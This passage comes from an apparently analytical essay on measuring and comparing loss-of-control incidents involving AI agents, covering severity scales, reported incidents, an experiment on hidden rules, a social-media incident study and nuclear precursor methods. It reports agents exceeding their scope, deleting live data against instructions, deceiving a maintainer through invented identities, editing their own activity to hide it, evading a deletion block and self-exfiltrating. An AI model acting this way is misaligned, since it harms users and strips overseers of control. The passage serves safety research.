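A more serious problem is that each scenario has the same score on the chart's two axes, severity and persistence, because both scores come from one estimate of cost. The method therefore cannot represent a scenario with high persistence and low severity, such as an AI system that nobody can switch off but that does little damage. Stix and colleagues think the two are close to equivalent for their 12 scenarios, and they list cases where severity and persistence differ as a subject for future research.

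### Gruetzemacher's classes

Gruetzemacher starts from the Safety Report's definition, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so the framework mainly covers catastrophes. Extremely costly cases can be adversarial, meaning that an AI system deliberately undermines human control, or accidental, as when many AI systems interact too quickly for anyone to supervise. If oversight of a system has failed in some ways but full control is straightforward to restore, the system is "sub-LOC", or below the threshold for a loss of control.

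Severity is a separate matter, and Gruetzemacher grades it in three classes according to how much disruption of critical infrastructure an incident would justify:

- Class 0 incidents justify no significant restrictions on critical infrastructure. Shutting down a single data centre is about the limit.
- Class 1 incidents justify significant restrictions, for instance on networks or whole regions of a cloud service.
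- Class 2 incidents justify a widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, possibly including electricity.

As a rule of thumb, an incident reaches a class when it does about as much damage as that class of restrictions would. The class therefore depends on the society as well as the AI system. A country with good reserves of food and power could survive a shutdown more easily, so a smaller incident would justify one. Gruetzemacher also proposes security measures, such as physical shutdown switches that no software can override, to turn some impossible cases into extremely costly ones.

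Class 0 fits the framework poorly because it includes incidents that developers can trivially stop without outside help, while the framework is supposed to cover only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly. Gruetzemacher's example is an agent that spreads malware through many previously unknown security flaws before its operators detect and terminate it. Such an agent could do enormous damage even though it was easy to stop. Gruetzemacher accepts that the boundaries between classes are unclear and doesn't cover how anyone would detect or verify a loss of control. The classes could help officials who already understand an incident choose a proportionate response, but they don't include a test for recognising an incident as it develops.

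### One deletion on three scales

In another invented case, an online retailer uses an agent to tidy a test copy of its customer database and tells the agent not to touch the live one. The agent deletes the live database. Staff stop the agent within ten minutes and recover half the records from an old backup, but the rest are permanently lost. The company estimates its loss at $2 million.

Under the warning levels, this is an isolated real-world incident, which suggests Level 2, though on the loosest reading the measurable harm alone would make it Level 4. The deletion might not count at all. The agent concealed nothing and acquired no new access, so the nearest indicator is goal misgeneralisation, and simply mistaking one database for another might not qualify as that.

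On Apollo's scale, a loss of $2 million scores 43, well within Deviation. The permanent loss of half the data makes little difference to persistence as Stix and colleagues define it. They compare interrupting harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through its fall, which does not require standing the fallen ones up again. Once staff have stopped the agent, it causes no further harm. However, the chart bases its persistence score on the total cost, which includes the lost records.

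For Gruetzemacher, the deletion is below the scale because staff regained control in ten minutes, even though they never recovered all the data.

Small changes to the case move it on one scale and leave it in place on another:

| Case | Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Stix and colleagues | Gruetzemacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original deletion | Level 2, or 4 on the loosest reading | Deviation (43) | Below the scale |
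| Agents do the same at forty companies in a month | Level 3, or 4 if this counts as widespread | Deviation: the combined loss is only $80 million | Below the scale |
| One deletion at a payments company costs $5 billion, with no wider disruption | Same as the original | Bounded (66) | Below the scale, or Class 0 |
| The agent deletes nothing, but copies itself to several cloud providers and resists removal | Level 4 | Persistent but not severe, so the method cannot place it | Adversarial, and Class 1 if removing it requires closing parts of the cloud |

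The warning levels depend mostly on how often something has happened and in how many places. Apollo's degrees depend on cost, and Gruetzemacher's classes on how much people would have to shut down. No formula converts one scale into another, so an analyst who calls an incident "serious" needs to say on which scale. For the original deletion, recording separately when the unauthorised effect occurred, when the harm occurred and when control was regained would be more informative than any of the three scales.

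### Whether the stages come in order

None of these scales establishes that a loss of control would pass through the levels in order. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that members of their working group thought loss of control "may emerge gradually", but in the executive summary they write that it is "most likely to emerge gradually". They present no data on how fast a loss of control would unfold, and such data could hardly exist, since nobody has documented a severe case. The criteria also allow levels to be skipped. If the world were at Level 1 and an AI system disabled a power grid while pursuing its own objectives, the level would go straight to 5.

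It is also unclear whether a warning level can fall. Governments lower their terrorism threat levels when the danger recedes, but several of the AI criteria describe past events, such as measurable harm having occurred. Once met, these criteria stay met, so without a time limit the level could only rise. One remedy would be to count only indications from, for instance, the past twelve months, and to drop those that developers have demonstrably fixed.

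Apollo's degrees describe how events end, so they don't have to occur in sequence. Stix and colleagues think an event could cascade from one degree to the next and that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse, but they don't say which ones or how to recognise them. A strict loss of control is irreversible by definition.

Gruetzemacher gives a reason to expect incidents to skip steps on the scale. Those that outgrow a single data centre would probably involve many cooperating agents or copies of one system, so the problem is unlikely to pass through a stage at which responders need to close only two or three data centres before it reaches a great many. Gruetzemacher also describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period when a capable system has begun to operate independently but has not yet built up backup copies and infrastructure. This is closer to a true stage of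 an event than the numbered classes are, since the system's position gets stronger as the window closes. Responders could look for the end of this window by checking whether the system still depends on computers they can identify.

### Gradual and sudden loss

Gruetzemacher calls one form of gradual loss "slow capture", in which, over several years, people come to depend on AI in important sectors, forget how to do the work themselves, and let their oversight weaken. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who similarly distinguishes "going out with a whimper", in which people slowly lose the ability to compete with AI systems that seek influence, from "going out with a bang", in which such systems cause a sudden breakdown. Stix and colleagues call gradual loss a "creeping problem", because the moment when control is lost may be hard to identify, especially in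 advance. Stage scales work least well for gradual loss, since there may be no event to mark the start of each stage.

A sudden loss of control need not involve a hostile AI system. Gruetzemacher's "cascade event" is a chain of failures that spreads between AI systems faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs can crash a stock market in minutes. Chin and colleagues argue more generally that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it. If faulty software stopped food deliveries across a country, people would have lost control of their food supply, though nothing else would have gained control of it. An analyst watching for scheming, deception and self-preservation might see no warning of such a loss.

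Gradual and sudden loss can also be two parts of the same process. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be a misaligned goal or an ordinary malfunction. They compare this state to a bomb that somebody has assembled but not lit. The conditions may build up over years, through reasonable decisions to give AI systems more access, while the loss may happen within an afternoon. Until the loss happens, it is "suspended", and people may not know whether their safeguards are preventing it or the trigger just hasn't occurred.

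Stix and colleagues consider it highly unlikely that a society in this state would avoid a loss of control forever, because every change to the systems or their access brings another chance of one. Whether they are right depends on how the risk changes over time. If each change carried a 1 per cent chance of a loss of control, the chance of at least one in a hundred changes would be about 63 per cent. If the risk started at 1 per cent but better safeguards halved it with each change, the total would stay below 2 per cent however many changes followed. Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to keep widening what AI systems can reach, which would make it difficult to keep reducing the risk in this way. Their pessimism is reasonable if that expectation is correct, but a risk above zero is not enough to justify it.

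The difference between slow conditions and a sudden trigger also explains why a scale of accumulated evidence cannot describe how a single event unfolds. A warning level summarises what people know about many AI systems on a given date. Similarly, the World Health Organization's pandemic phases describe how far a disease has spread, but a doctor cannot use them to tell how ill a patient is or how her illness will progress. In the July intrusion, Hugging Face had shut the agents out before the public learned of the attack, so a warning level based on published evidence could not have changed during it.

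The level can also rise while individual systems become safer. If agents cause ten incidents in a million tasks one year and twenty in four million the next, the rate per task halves, but the number of incidents doubles and the case for calling them widespread gets stronger. More thorough reporting would also raise the number of recorded incidents. Even many indications may be weak evidence. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed the evidence and found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios. It recommends research that can detect how capabilities interact, which a count of indicators does not measure.

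An analyst describing a single event needs stages taken from that event's timeline, such as the agent's first change to a forbidden system or the first failed attempt to stop the agent. The order of these stages can vary between incidents, and an agent that acts quickly can change a forbidden system before any alert goes off.

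## Comparing incidents that caused harm with incidents that did not

After breaking several incidents into steps, an analyst can compare them to find which step turned an event into actual harm. The simplest way is the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843. If two cases match in every respect except one, and only one case ends in harm, that difference is probably part of the cause. The invented company whose coding agent deleted a folder recovered everything from a backup. If a second company had the same agent, task and permissions but no backup, and permanently lost its data, the missing backup would be the obvious explanation.

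Real incidents never match this well. They involve different models, tasks and organisations, and too few are well documented to rule out every difference, so comparing them mostly produces hypotheses. Analysts test these by process tracing, which means following a single case link by link and asking what evidence each link should have left if the hypothesis were true. Political scientists use the term "hoop test" for a test that can refute a claim but not prove it. For example, the claim that a guard stopped a burglary fails if he was at home that night, but his being on duty doesn't prove it. In a "smoking-gun test", analysts look for evidence that would nearly prove the claim, such as film of the guard chasing the burglar away. The lack of a film would count for little against the claim.

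### Four incidents

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model proposed malicious code to a public software project. It then used invented identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

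Two days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) names the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 made a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

The other two cases come from ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), a study for the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, describes both. In February 2026, an agent proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. When Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. In the other case, a user asked Google's coding tool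 Antigravity to clear a cache, and it erased the user's whole drive without asking for confirmation.

| Incident | Access | Unauthorised act | What stopped it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Open internet, with safeguards against hacking switched off | Proposing malicious code to a public project and deceiving people to get it accepted | A maintainer refused the code; AISI stopped the agents | None found |
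| Anthropic's evaluations | Real organisations, because of a misconfiguration | Breaking into three organisations; releasing a malicious package | Not the limits of the test, which failed | Three breaches; the package ran on 15 systems |
| matplotlib | An account for proposing code, and a way to publish online | Publicly shaming the maintainer | The maintainer kept the code out, but nobody stopped the post | To the maintainer; none to the library |
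| Erased drive | The user's files, with the power to delete them | Erasing a drive when asked to clear a cache | Nothing | Loss, possibly permanent, of years of photographs and client work |

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, puts incidents with and without harm at the same level of its six-level warning scale. It places AISI's test, Anthropic's evaluations and the intrusion into Hugging Face at Level 2, although AISI found no harm and Anthropic and Hugging Face did.

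### Which condition made the difference

AISI's and Anthropic's incidents are the closest to a matched pair. In both, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software that other people use. The code in AISI's test needed a maintainer's approval and never got it, while the package in Anthropic's evaluations reached 15 systems. Public package collections generally let anyone publish without prior approval, so there may have been nobody who could have rejected the package. But the tests also differed in their tasks and in how the agents got internet access, so this pair alone is weak evidence that requiring approval prevented harm.

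The matplotlib case contains a better comparison, because the same agent took two actions involving the same person within a few days. The agent's code needed Shambaugh's approval and never entered the library, but it could publish its blog post without anyone's approval, and the post hurt him. Similarly, the deletion of the drive took effect before the user could object. These cases suggest that an unauthorised act causes harm when it takes effect before someone outside the agent's control can refuse it.

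The four cases give little support to the more intuitive explanation that harm depends on how determined or deceptive the agent is. The most elaborate deception caused no known harm, and what looks like a simple misunderstanding destroyed years of somebody's work.

Process tracing can test the first explanation inside AISI's incident. If the maintainer's refusal prevented the harm, the code must not have reached users some other way. The explanation mostly passes this hoop test, because the project never accepted the code. However, a member of the public who suspected that the code was malicious did open it. The refusal didn't protect that person, but using an isolated environment built for examining such software did. The refusal also didn't stop the agent. When somebody challenged the proposed code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing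 under a new identity. AISI's security team ended the attempt. An analyst who records only one thing that "stopped the incident" would miss the difference between protecting users and stopping the agent, and might conclude that a project with careful maintainers doesn't need anyone to watch the agents.

The earlier links are harder to establish. AISI reports that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. This may have made agents more likely to exceed their scope, but it was not necessary, because agents in other runs did the same with all the instructions they needed. Open internet access was necessary, but every run had it, so it can't explain why agents exceeded their scope in ten runs but not in the rest.

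The choice of model seems to explain more. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 contained unsanctioned actions, compared with one of 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 with the other five models. But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and material that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity, so the nine runs may be more like one event that spread than nine separate decisions by the model.

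The main alternative explanation for the matplotlib agent's behaviour is that its owner told it to attack Shambaugh. The owner later shared the agent's standing instructions, which were not explicitly designed to produce an attack, as one would expect if the agent had acted on its own initiative. This is weak evidence because the owner had an interest in the answer and could have given the agent other instructions separately.

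### An experiment on rules and opportunities

An experiment can vary one condition while holding the others fixed, which no collection of real incidents allows. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, recorded 1,800 runs of five AI models on simulated tasks in 16 areas of work, such as sorting email, issuing refunds and managing databases. The tasks were legitimate, a permitted way to finish safely always existed, and nobody tried to trick the agents. The researchers, who work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, varied three conditions:

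- **Pressure:** whether the agent faced an urgent deadline or a similar constraint.
- **Missing rules:** whether the agent could still see what it was forbidden to do. Agents on long tasks often work from a summary of earlier steps, because the full history no longer fits. In half of the runs, the summary left out the prohibitions.
- **Opportunity:** whether a forbidden action became technically possible partway through the task.

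A run counted as a loss of control only if an unauthorised action changed something in the simulated environment. Considering such an action, or attempting one that the system blocked, did not count. In the main experiment, which covered six of the areas, each combination of rules and opportunity had 300 runs:

| | Forbidden action impossible | Forbidden action possible |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9.3% |
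| Rules missing | 0% | 55% |

Pressure mattered much less. When the rules were missing and the action was possible, adding pressure raised the rate from 49 to 61 per cent, but one of the five models did slightly better under pressure.

Ying and colleagues then tested agents in ten new areas, with pressure, missing rules and an opportunity in every run. Agents took a forbidden action in 62 per cent of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 30 per cent for the best model to 92 per cent for the worst. When the researchers restored the rules and repeated the 250 runs, there were no violations. Shortening the history was harmless if the summary kept the rules. In four of the areas, such summaries led to no violations in 100 runs, while summaries that omitted the rules led to violations in 87 of 100.

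The two zeros in the table follow from the experiment's design, because an agent cannot take a forbidden action that isn't available. Ying and colleagues report that the combined effect of missing rules and opportunity is 45.7 percentage points larger than the sum of the separate effects. That figure is 55 minus 9.3, which is the effect of hiding the rules from an agent that is able to break them. This effect is large and useful to know about.

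The claim that restoring the rules "eliminates" violations is also too strong. It holds for the ten later areas, but in 28 runs across the first six, agents broke rules they could see. The published totals show that all 28 came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a research artefact. That task produced 78 violations, but only 50 of its runs combined missing rules with an opportunity. At least 28 of the violations must therefore have happened with the rules visible, and 28 is the total for all six areas. On this task, then, agents crossed a visible boundary in 28 of 50 runs, or 56 per cent. The figures for individual models imply that two of the five models did so every time, a third model did so in eight runs out of ten, and the other two never did.

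Ying and colleagues label this task's mechanism "path exhaustion", which suggests that agents searched unapproved places after running out of approved ones. They could still have reported that they were stuck. AISI's agents were in a similar position when a faulty prompt implied that no permitted solution existed, and in the July intrusion agents concentrated on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. Keeping the rules visible to agents seems to work well until there appears to be no permitted way to complete the task. After that, whether it works appears to depend heavily on the model.

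The experiment supports part of what the four cases suggest. AISI had not specifically told its agents to leave real people alone, because it thought models trained to behave well did not need such instructions. An agent with no visible rule and a wide choice of actions faces roughly the conditions that produced the experiment's 55 and 62 per cent rates. But the experiment measures only whether an agent takes an unauthorised action, not whether harm follows. It counts a cancelled meeting and a permanent deletion of records equally, and its simulated world has no maintainers who might refuse to cooperate. Evidence of how unauthorised actions lead to harm must therefore still come from real cases.

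### What 698 reported incidents add

Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched on a much larger scale for evidence of scheming and related behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts from the social network X. Each post mentioned AI and either a term for scheming or an expression of shock or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared conversation. An inexpensive AI model discarded 94.6 per cent of the posts as clearly unrelated, which left 183,420.

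Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 for the strength and credibility of their evidence. A post scored 5 if a transcript or screenshot clearly showed behaviour that looked misaligned or covert and an innocent explanation was less plausible. A 9 required unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour. In all, 895 posts scored 5 or more. Many described the same events, including 112 about one agent that deleted a user's emails and ignored her orders to stop. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 698 incidents:

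| Score | Incidents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 516 |
| 6 | 152 |
| 7 | 29 |
| 8 | 1 (matplotlib) |
| 9 | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents only just qualified, so the total depends heavily on how reliable the scoring is around 5. Two experts scored 52 posts to check it. Their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, with large disagreements counting more than small ones. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 when compared with the experts' consensus. That consensus was mostly an average of two people's scores, which cancels out some of their individual errors, so any competent judge should agree with it more closely than the two experts agree with each other. The model's higher figure therefore doesn't show that it judged better than a person. The researchers also chose Claude Opus 4.6 because it did best of nine models on those same 52 posts, which slightly inflates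 its result.

The study also merged posts imperfectly. It counts five posts about Replit as five incidents, although by its own descriptions they cover two events and a round-up of several companies' failures. Mistakes like this would have to be very common to affect the study's best-known finding, that incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold.

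More complaining about AI therefore doesn't fully explain the rising count. But people may well have been using agents more. Several new agentic models came out during those five months, as did OpenClaw, the free software behind some of the best-known incidents. So the count could have risen even if the rate per task did not. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that models became more inclined to scheme.

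Most of the harms were limited in scope, low in severity or easy to recover from. The researchers attribute this to the kind of work agents do. Agents mostly handle code and data, which people can often restore from backups or earlier versions. Some of the exceptions were costly:

- A coding agent deleted an organisation's entire live infrastructure, including two and a half years of students' work.
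- An agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt an environment, which caused a 13-hour outage.
- An agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund sent about $270,000 in tokens to a stranger who had asked for a tiny fraction of that, and the token's price fell by 60 per cent.

In the most serious case, a lawsuit alleges a link between a chatbot's conversations with a vulnerable person and a murder and suicide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues treat this case as a less straightforward example of scheming because the chatbot may not have understood what it was encouraging.

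These cases indicate that harm also depends on whether the act can be undone, which four incidents could not show clearly. Many of the deletions took effect without anyone's approval but did little damage because somebody could undo them. An unauthorised act seems most likely to cause serious harm when nobody can refuse it beforehand or reverse it afterwards.

### Counts since March

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience now runs the Loss of Control Observatory, which still collects reports from X with funding from AISI. Its report of 28 August 2026 counted 306 incidents in July, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year, according to IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report. Most did no great harm, but a growing share were in the more serious categories, especially for deception and for acting against users' intentions, according to Arab48's *تزايد حوادث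 فقدان السيطرة على أنظمة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). In one August case, a personal agent in Australia removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym session to make room for its user. It apologised but could not put the stranger back.

Incidents nearly doubled from June to July, from 158 to 306, but June was unusually quiet. The two months together account for 464 of the year's incidents, which leaves 1,200 for the other months, an average of at least 200 each. July's rate of about ten a day was also roughly the same as in the last 32 days of the earlier study, which found 319 incidents in that period. If the counting method has stayed the same, these figures are better evidence of a steep rise up to March than of one since then.

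The Observatory's name can also mislead. According to Eastern Eye, the Observatory records a loss-of-control incident when there is clear evidence suggesting scheming or related behaviour. The case of the agent at the gym meets that criterion, but it was not a loss of control under the International AI Safety Report's definition.

### How selection distorts the comparison

Comparing harmful incidents with harmless ones works only if both kinds are recorded. The Observatory depends on people, mostly software developers, who notice odd behaviour, understand it, are free to discuss it and use X. It will miss incidents where an employer forbids sharing transcripts or the user never realises that an agent has misled them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues think the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count.

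Other records select incidents differently. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue that draws heavily on news reports, added 148 incidents of all kinds from May to July 2026, less than half the Observatory's count for July alone. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined three public databases into 9,001 incidents since 2016, more than two-thirds of them from an OECD monitor that groups news stories. It compared 1,901 of these with the financial filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent themselves. A near miss inside a company may have no outside witness and no news story, in which case it goes unrecorded unless the company reports it. AISI's test was an exception because AISI chose to publish it.

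Records can also get the outcome wrong. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the same monitor with an AI-generated summary, classifies the Observatory's July figures as realised harm and cites cyberattacks on real individuals. If those cyberattacks are the ones in AISI's test, as seems likely, the entry records a near miss as harm. An analyst who drew both groups from such a database could end up comparing incidents that had the same outcome.

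Selective reporting can even create a pattern that doesn't exist. Harmless acts tend to be reported only if they are alarming, as when an agent invents people to deceive a maintainer, while ordinary blunders tend to be reported only if they do damage, as when a tool erases a drive. Among reported cases, alarming behaviour will seem to go with harmless outcomes, even if deceptive agents are more dangerous. This is a good reason to distrust the earlier suggestion that an agent's deceptiveness mattered little. The comparison between the matplotlib agent's code and its blog post is less affected by this problem, because both acts belong to the same reported case.

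Incident reports also leave out the uses in which nothing went wrong, so comparing the number of incidents can mislead. Suppose that reports describe thirty harmful deletions by agents that never ask for confirmation and ten by agents that do. If people ran 90,000 tasks with the first kind of agent and 10,000 with the second, the agents that asked for confirmation had fewer reported deletions but a higher rate of harm, at one in 1,000 tasks compared with one in 3,000. Nobody outside the AI companies has the totals needed to calculate these rates for real agents. AISI's report is unusually valuable here because it gives the number of runs in which nothing happened.

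### Error or intent

The word "unauthorised" is also a difficulty because it covers both an agent that misunderstands its instructions and one that understands and disregards them. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to assume a mundane error in doubtful cases. Yet their 698 incidents include the erased drive, which they describe as a misinterpreted instruction. They concede that limited ability may explain most of the severe harms they found better than scheming does.

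A confirmation prompt would probably have saved the drive, because an agent that has misread a request has no reason to avoid the prompt. It would be less reliable against an agent like the one in the study that recognised it was blocked from deleting files and found another way to delete them.

You can seldom tell from an agent's own account which kind of case it is. In many of the study's incidents, the AI system "admitted" to deceiving its user when confronted, but a chatbot may agree with an angry user whether or not the accusation is true. The reasoning it wrote beforehand is somewhat better evidence, though it has the same weakness as in the July transcripts. An agent's behavior after it meets an obstacle is more informative. Someone who has misunderstood an instruction usually stops when corrected and has no reason to cover anything up. By that standard, the erased drive looks like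 an error. AISI's agent altered its earlier activity once somebody challenged it, so that case does not look like an error, although AISI cannot yet tell when the agent understood that the people it was deceiving were real.

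## Estimating how likely one step is to lead to the next

Comparing incidents can suggest which step turned an unauthorised act into harm, but not how likely that step is to follow the next unauthorised act. An analyst can't estimate that probability by counting severe losses of control, since nobody has documented any. Nuclear engineers had a similar problem in the 1970s, because there had been too few serious reactor accidents to calculate a rate. They learned to estimate the chance of an accident from events that had stopped short of one.

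### Accident precursors in nuclear power

In 1978, a committee that reviewed reactor safety for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended closer study of precursors, events that contain some but not all of the steps needed for a serious accident. The NRC started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in the summer of 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. For each event it selects, the programme estimates how likely that event was to end in core damage, meaning serious damage to the reactor's fuel.

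Analysts make this estimate with event trees. An event tree is a diagram that starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside electricity, and branches on whether each required safety function works. Every path ends in either a safe state or core damage. Fault trees, a second kind of diagram, show which combinations of broken parts would disable each safety function. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) reports that the programme's first models covered only four initiating events for each of the two American reactor designs. By 2016, the model that the NRC used for training had 29 event trees and 2,144 accident sequences.

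Analysts study a real event by setting the chance of every failure that occurred to 1 and recalculating the tree. Safeguards that worked or weren't needed keep their usual chance of failing, so even if a pump started, the calculation includes the chance that it might not have. The first result ignores repairs, so analysts then allow for the chance that the crew could have restored what had failed.

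Smith, Kelly and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation*, give a small example. After an initiating event, the core is damaged if any two of components A, B and C fail, or if component D fails. The chances of failure are 0.1 for A, 0.2 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.005 for D. If an initiating event occurs and nothing is known to be broken, the chance of core damage is about 4 per cent. But if C is already out of order, a failure of A, B or D is enough by itself, and the chance becomes:

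1 − (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.995) = 0.28

This is the conditional core damage probability. Even if the core survived such an event, the chance of core damage had been more than one in four.

When a component is broken for weeks but no initiating event occurs, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. If component C was broken for 30 days, and an initiating event had a 1 per cent chance of occurring in that time, the fault raised the chance of core damage from 0.04 to 0.28 per cent. The result for the fault is the difference, 0.24 percentage points.

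Under NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), an event generally counts as a precursor if its result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. An initial screening removes about 85 per cent of reported events.

### Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island

On 24 September 1977, a false signal at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio closed a valve and cut off the water to one of its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. According to the NRC data sheet *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, pressure then rose, and a relief valve opened and closed nine times before sticking open and letting coolant escape. The pressure fell from 2,255 to 875 pounds per square inch in about 21 minutes. After about 25 minutes, an operator realised that the valve was stuck and closed a second valve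 to stop the leak. The reactor had been running at only 9 per cent power, so it had much less heat to lose than at full power.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island after a similar loss of feedwater. A light on the control panel led the operators to assume that it had shut. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes, and the core was badly damaged. Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse during the 1977 event. An editor's note to his account, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, says the two events began almost identically. The main difference was how long the operators took to recognise the leak. The data sheet on Davis-Besse includes an event tree with the step that was missing from the 1977 event, an operator failing to close the second valve. But the NRC already knew to look for that step, because it drew up the tree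 after Three Mile Island.

The NRC later calculated a conditional core damage probability of one in a thousand for the Davis-Besse event, just high enough to class it as a significant precursor. It would not have stood out, because the NRC lists ten other significant precursors in the eighteen months before Three Mile Island, eight of them with higher values. The value for an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California was 0.3. The eleven values add up to 0.37, mostly because of Rancho Seco. By these figures, one accident in that period was unsurprising, but anyone using them to predict it would have picked the wrong plant and the wrong sequence of events. Readers of the Davis-Besse event description, however, would have known that a relief valve could stick open without the operators noticing.

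That knowledge also had to reach other plants. In *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse*, Denton responds to newspaper reports that Babcock & Wilcox, which made both reactors, had uncovered information relevant to the operators of its plants when it analyzed the 1977 event.

The programme's early results suggest that the industry learned. The NRC identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and estimated that severe core damage would occur about once in 430 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was about once in 6,250 reactor-years, although the number of precursors per year hardly changed. Sattison attributes the lower figure partly to better safety systems and extra protection, but warns against reading long-term trends into the programme's reports because its models and selection rules kept changing.

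### Why a fixed ratio does not work

Counting near misses would be a simpler way to estimate the risk if a fixed share of them turned into accidents. Herbert Heinrich, an American writer on industrial safety, proposed such a share in the 1930s. He estimated that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury.

*Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (2018), which uses data from more than 25,000 workplaces, separates two claims drawn from the triangle. One is that minor and severe events occur in a stable ratio, and the other is that they have similar causes. The numbers in the ratio have weak support. According to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, the safety writer Fred Manuele pointed out that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explanation, and that his original data are no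 longer available. The second claim matters more for prevention, because if severe injuries have different causes from minor ones, a company can reduce its minor injuries and leave the risk of a death unchanged.

The NRC's results are strong evidence against using one ratio for every kind of near miss. Among the programme's 63 precursors for 1985 alone, the estimated chance of leading to an accident ranged from less than one in a billion to about one in a hundred. Two plants with the same number of precursors could therefore face very different risks.

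A ratio would be even less reliable for AI incidents, because the count depends on who reports them. Heinrich's ratio would give about five major accidents for the Loss of Control Observatory's 1,664 incidents. If better search tools had found twice as many incidents, it would have given about ten, even though the agents were no more dangerous.

The nuclear method avoids this problem because analysts ask what else had to go wrong in each event. But it depends on conditions that hardly exist for AI. Sattison explains that US law requires plants to report any failure of a safety function and that the NRC keeps inspectors permanently on site, so almost nothing goes unreported. Analysts also need to know how often each safeguard fails when it is needed. The NRC's programme estimated this from the number of failures and the number of times the safeguard was called on in tests or real events. Its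 analysts started with a published risk study that had mapped many of the ways to reach core damage. There is no comparable map for AI agents, and companies seldom publish how many times a permission check worked.

### A model of repeated attempts

Unlike a reactor part, an agent can keep trying. If a permission check has a small chance of failing, an agent that tests it twenty times is much more likely to get through than one that tests it once. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, by Mohamed Aly Bouke of Multimedia University in Malaysia, models how this chance builds up. The model comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that doctors use to study how long patients live when they could die of several causes.

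At each attempt, one of three things can end the agent's work:

- it completes the task within its authorised limits;
- it stops safely, by declaring the task impossible or asking a person for help;
- it causes an out-of-scope effect, a change to something its operator had not authorised it to touch.

Otherwise the agent continues. This includes the case in which it tries something unauthorised and a safeguard blocks it. The model uses these symbols:

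| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | The budget: the largest number of attempts the agent may make |
| s | The chance that an attempt completes the task |
| g | The chance that the agent stops safely at that attempt |
| a | The chance that the agent tries something out of scope |
| b | The chance that the environment lets such a try succeed |
| e | The chance of an out-of-scope effect |
| d | The chance that an outside monitor stops the agent |
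| h | The chance that the work ends at that attempt for any reason: s + g + e + d |
| F(K) | The chance of an out-of-scope effect within K attempts |

Each of the chances from s to h applies to a single attempt, on the condition that the agent is still working when it makes it. The chance of an effect has two parts:

e = a × b

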